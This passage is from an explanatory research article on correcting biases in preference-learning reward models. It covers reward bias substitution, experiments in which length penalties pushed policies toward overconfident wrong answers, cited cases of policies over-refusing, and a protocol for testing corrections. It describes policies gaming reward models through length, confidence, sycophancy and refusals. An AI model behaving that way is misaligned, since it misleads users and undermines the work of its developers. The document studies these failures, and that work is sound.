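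Two further measurements would help explain a frequency effect. The first is how often each word appears in the chosen and rejected responses of the training data. If the effect disappeared after controlling for the difference between them, the reward model probably learned it from the preference labels. The second is how probable each version of a response is under the base model. If that accounted for the effect, it would support Christian and colleagues' suggestion that a preference for common words comes from pretraining. If the estimated frequency effect were instead precise and close to zero, that would suggest that the preference they found when reward models scored single words doesn't extend to full responses.

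## Does the correction survive training a policy against the reward model?

The correction doesn't always survive. It can pass every test on a fixed set of responses and still produce a worse policy, because the policy writes new responses.

Two more answers to the February question show how. This time, suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus 0.05 per word, plus 1.2 if the wording is confident.

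| Answer | Words | True quality | Score | Score without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It definitely has 28 days. | 5 | 1 | 2.45 | 2.20 |
| It has 28 days, or, if I remember correctly, 29 in a leap year. | 14 | 2 | 2.70 | 2.00 |

Removing the length bonus gives A, B and C scores of 1, 2 and 2, which looks like a perfect correction on those three. It also makes selection between the two new answers return the confident, less complete one. Hedges take extra words, so the length bonus had been offsetting the bonus for confidence.

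The result also depends on which answers the policy can write. A policy that sometimes writes "It definitely has 28 days, or 29 in a leap year" would lose nothing, because the reward model scores that answer highest with or without the correction.

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of failure "reward bias substitution", in which removing one shortcut leads the policy to exploit another, with no gain in true quality.

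### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same starting model with the same KL penalty, one against the original reward and the other against the corrected reward. The classification depends on how the policies differ in true quality and whether they differ in the average of any other spurious feature.

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | At least one changes |
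|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Success with side effects is easy to mistake for plain success because the policy does improve. The definition also counts changes in either direction, so a length correction that made the policy less confident without improving its answers would count as substitution, even though the policy would be exploiting confidence less.

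Whether the correction survives policy training can also depend on which responses the developers used to estimate it. A length correction fitted to human preferences may work even if one fitted to a language model's preferences does not.

### Why scores on fixed responses can't separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on the checking responses can reliably separate success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection, even if it uses the true quality of every checking response. The result covers ranking accuracy, win rates between fixed responses, correlations with length and any combination of these, so it applies to RewardBench and RM-Bench.

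The proof constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy but have different outcomes. Let $L$ be a response's length, $F$ its confidence and $Q$ its true quality, each shifted to have an average of zero. The original reward is $L + F + Q$, and the corrected reward is $F + Q$. These rewards and the checking responses are the same in all four cases, so every score is the same.

In the starting policy's responses, the three features follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and length may correlate with the other two. Rewarding length then also raises whatever goes with length in that policy's writing. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, removing the length term changes the trained policy's averages by

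$$\Delta F = -\frac{\rho_{LF}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta Q = -\frac{\rho_{LQ}}{\beta},$$

where $\rho_{LF}$ and $\rho_{LQ}$ are the correlations of length with confidence and with quality. Here are four starting policies with $\beta = 1$.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
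| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The paper uses +0.5 for the correlation with confidence. The correlation is negative here to match the February example, in which longer answers hedge more, but the outcomes are the same. A fifth starting policy, with both correlations at zero, would show no effect.

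A larger benchmark doesn't solve the problem. Even with added pairs that test sycophancy or formatting, the responses would still be fixed and wouldn't show how length and confidence correlate in a particular policy's writing.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but scores on fixed responses can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise. The models' RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well best-of-N selection worked and 0.61 with how well reinforcement learning worked.

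The proof also requires that the responses used for checking come from somewhere other than the starting policy. If developers sample them from that policy and know $\beta$, they can weight each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$ to estimate what the trained policy would write. But the estimate is unreliable when training favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

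Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every reward leaves all rankings the same but has the same effect on training as doubling $\beta$. If B scores 1 point above A and $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of B against A by 7.4. Halving the gap reduces that factor to 2.7. A correction that shrinks the scores could therefore seem to reduce exploitation when it has only weakened the training.

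### What the trained policies' responses add

A second theorem shows that researchers can always identify the outcome if they also have responses from the policies trained against the original and the corrected reward. The proof is short because averages over these responses define the outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the rewards and features stay within fixed bounds on the starting policy's responses, and that no tracked feature duplicates a combination of the others. It also assumes that each feature can vary while the others stay the same. Real text satisfies this last condition only roughly, since a five-word answer can't contain 20 exclamation marks.

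The most demanding requirements are the practical ones of measuring true quality and listing the spurious features in advance. If researchers track length, confidence and sycophancy, they can rule out substitution among those three, but the policy might have started inventing quotations instead.

An average can also stay the same when the individual values change. If a policy states 80% confidence in every answer before the correction, and afterwards states 60% in half of them and 100% in the rest, its average confidence is still 80%.

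With real samples, Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting any change larger than its margin of error. With four independent features and a 5% error rate for each, this rule would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, which they accept to miss fewer cases of substitution. In small experiments, the margins are wide, so the rule can easily miss changes in the other features. A claim of success should therefore state how large a change the experiment could have detected.

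### A length penalty that led to overconfidence

Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution in a language model trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B for 600 steps, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each penalty with four random seeds.

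They then tested the policies on new prompts from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
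| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the largest penalty, the policy was wrong more often on TriviaQA and more confident. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused both changes. Judged only by length and MMLU, the penalty would have looked successful. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

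The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the largest one. The fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points, but the experiment doesn't show that the shift toward confidence caused that fall. Lamparth and colleagues didn't test whether the reward became more dependent on confidence in the trained policy's responses, or whether the policy refused more questions. The accuracy of 0.41 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

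A fixed penalty also ignores the reward model's original preference for length: at 8 points per 100 tokens, a response 34 tokens shorter always gains 2.7 points. The penalty may therefore have replaced a preference for length with a preference for brevity. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports how closely a policy can follow whatever preference remains. It used a frozen model's scores as the reward and removed their length bias to four different degrees. The uncorrected reward favoured short responses, and the policy's responses became 35.2% shorter. With progressively stronger corrections, response length changed by −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%.

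A plausible reason for the pressure to move to confidence is that dropping a hedge both raises the reward model's score and reduces the length penalty. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models, including the one in the GRPO experiment, on answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer had this opening. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged.

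In other settings, training could push the policy toward other shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three larger policies with the same kind of penalty against a different reward model. The policies still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests.

Sycophancy is another candidate. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although this association doesn't show that it would.

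### Published corrections under best-of-N selection

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections, regression calibration and the linear probe. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and five reward models each selected one before and after correction. On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037, but the correlation within prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On GSM8K, the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096.

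The averages hide large differences between reward models.

| Reward model | Correlation within AlpacaEval prompts, before → after | Correlation within GSM8K prompts, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate against uncorrected choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 → 0.05 | 0.30 → 0.02 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 → −0.10 | 0.03 → 0.15 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 → −0.07 | 0.02 → 0.11 | 50.1% |
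| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 → −0.14 | −0.01 → 0.13 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 → −0.23 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 51.2% |

For the four newer models, the same method left a negative correlation with length on one set of prompts and a positive one on the other. Calibration also led AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B to choose slightly worse AlpacaEval responses. These two cases could be overcorrection or substitution, but the researchers didn't measure other features of the selected responses, so we can't tell which.

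The within-prompt correlation doesn't predict the outcome either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with the strongest correlation of the five on AlpacaEval but had the best win rate. All the win rates are close to 50%, and this measure controls for length imperfectly. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

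On AlpacaEval, the linear probe did better, failing only with AllenAI-Llama-8B. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the probe, but they judged it by the same standard.

### What 30 papers on corrections measured

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to establish plain success.

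In five of the papers, counting the two corrections in the re-test, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy's true quality. No paper measured the confidence of the trained policy's responses, the feature that changed in the GRPO experiment.

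The survey includes most of the methods aimed at named shortcuts.

| Method | Evidence from policies or selected responses | Other features tracked there |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Better than ordinary training at the same length | None |
| FiMi-RM | Better in all seven settings | None |
| Counterfactual pairs (Kim and colleagues) | Better, with one starting policy | None |
| CROME | Better, with one starting policy | Length and refusals |
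| Regression calibration | Better in its own paper; worse for two of five reward models in the re-test | None |
| Linear probe | Better for four of five reward models, worse for one | None |
| PRISM | Effect of the correction not isolated | None |
| Reweighting in *Patterning in Practice* | No policy trained | None |

With best-of-N selection, CROME's reward model chose refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than the uncorrected model did. This drawback is small, but it wouldn't be visible from a win rate alone, which is why the last column matters.

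The same correction can also have different results in different settings. When Singhal and colleagues balanced their training pairs by length, judges preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons on Stack but only 44% on RLCD. ODIN's results vary too. Bu and colleagues re-implemented it and found no advantage over ordinary training. Kim and colleagues' version did worse than ordinary training, but it also did worse than its own starting policy, so the training run may have failed.

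Many of these corrections may work well, even though the evidence is missing. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) comes closer to the standard than some other papers. It trained policies from two starting models against length-corrected reward models, and reported response length as well as benchmark scores. But both starting models belong to the Llama 3 family, so their writing may be similar in many ways. Lamparth and colleagues list the outcome as undetermined.

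### How to test a rationale loss

None of the 30 papers appears to study a rationale loss, and the GRPO experiment used an explicit penalty on length. A rationale loss doesn't target a single feature, so its effects could be different. It might reduce several shortcuts together by improving the reward model's measure of quality. It might also lead the policy to stop exploiting length and start exploiting whatever the critiques tend to praise, such as specific detail, which a policy can invent.

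The method of classifying outcomes still applies, because it requires only two policies to compare, however they came to differ. Lamparth and colleagues extend it to changes in the DPO loss or its data, and their recommendations suggest the following test.

1. **Train the reward models.** Use the same comparisons with and without the rationale loss, and include the control arms. Report the spread of each model's scores on a fixed set of responses, so that a change of scale is visible.
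2. **Choose two starting policies from different families.** A Llama model and a Qwen model would be suitable. If long answers are more accurate in one policy's writing and more padded in the other's, the same reward model could help one and harm the other.
3. **Optimise each policy.** Best-of-N selection is the cheaper option, and the scale of the scores doesn't affect it, because it uses only their order. But it can select only what the starting policy already writes. A short run of reinforcement learning can find new ways to exploit the reward, though researchers then need to match the scale of the scores or compare the policies at the same KL divergence.
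4. **Measure the same features in every policy's responses.** A rationale loss has no single target, so a change in any spurious feature matters.

| Feature | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Length | Average number of tokens per response |
| Token frequency | Average Zipf frequency of content words, on the same prompts |
| Confidence | Stated chance of being right, and the share of responses that hedge |
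| Sycophancy | Share of right answers the policy abandons when a user objects |
| Correctness | Accuracy on open questions with known answers |

5. **Compare the changes together.** Longer answers are fine if they are longer because they are more complete, and higher confidence is fine if accuracy rises with it. Multiple-choice accuracy isn't enough, since it stayed the same in the GRPO experiment while accuracy on open questions fell. Any judge of open-ended quality should be independent of the model that wrote the rationales, or it may share their biases.
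6. **If quality falls, try a partial correction.** Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating the test with only a fraction $c$ of the correction. For a rationale loss, researchers could mix the scores of the two reward models:

$$r_c = (1-c)\,r_{\text{without}} + c\,r_{\text{with}}.$$

For a correction that subtracts a length term, this formula gives exactly the partial correction in the paper. If some value of $c$ between 0 and 1 does better than the model without the rationale loss, the full change was too large. If none does, the loss has probably removed something useful or added a new shortcut, and using less of it won't help.

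No published study seems to have run this whole test on a rationale-trained reward model. R-Align's policy experiments come fairly close to it on correctness, but every policy started from the same model and was trained under a length limit.

The most similar test of another correction is in *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026). The method learns which directions in a reward model's internal state are associated with attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, then adjusts the reward head's weights to reduce their influence. It can correct several attributes at once. It raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs from 44.6% to 55.4%.

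Liu and colleagues used the original and edited Mistral reward models for best-of-N selection and GRPO, starting from one Qwen policy and one Llama policy. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the responses for quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy. The edited reward model reduced verbosity and sycophancy while quality stayed about the same. However, the quality ratings might not reflect a loss of factual accuracy like the one in the GRPO experiment, particularly if the judge is itself swayed by confident wording.

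This method edits only the reward head, the part of a scalar reward model that a rationale loss doesn't train directly. Researchers could therefore apply it to a rationale-trained model and run the policy test before and after the edit. If the edit made the policy's answers less verbose without making them less correct, the rationale loss had left some reliance on length.
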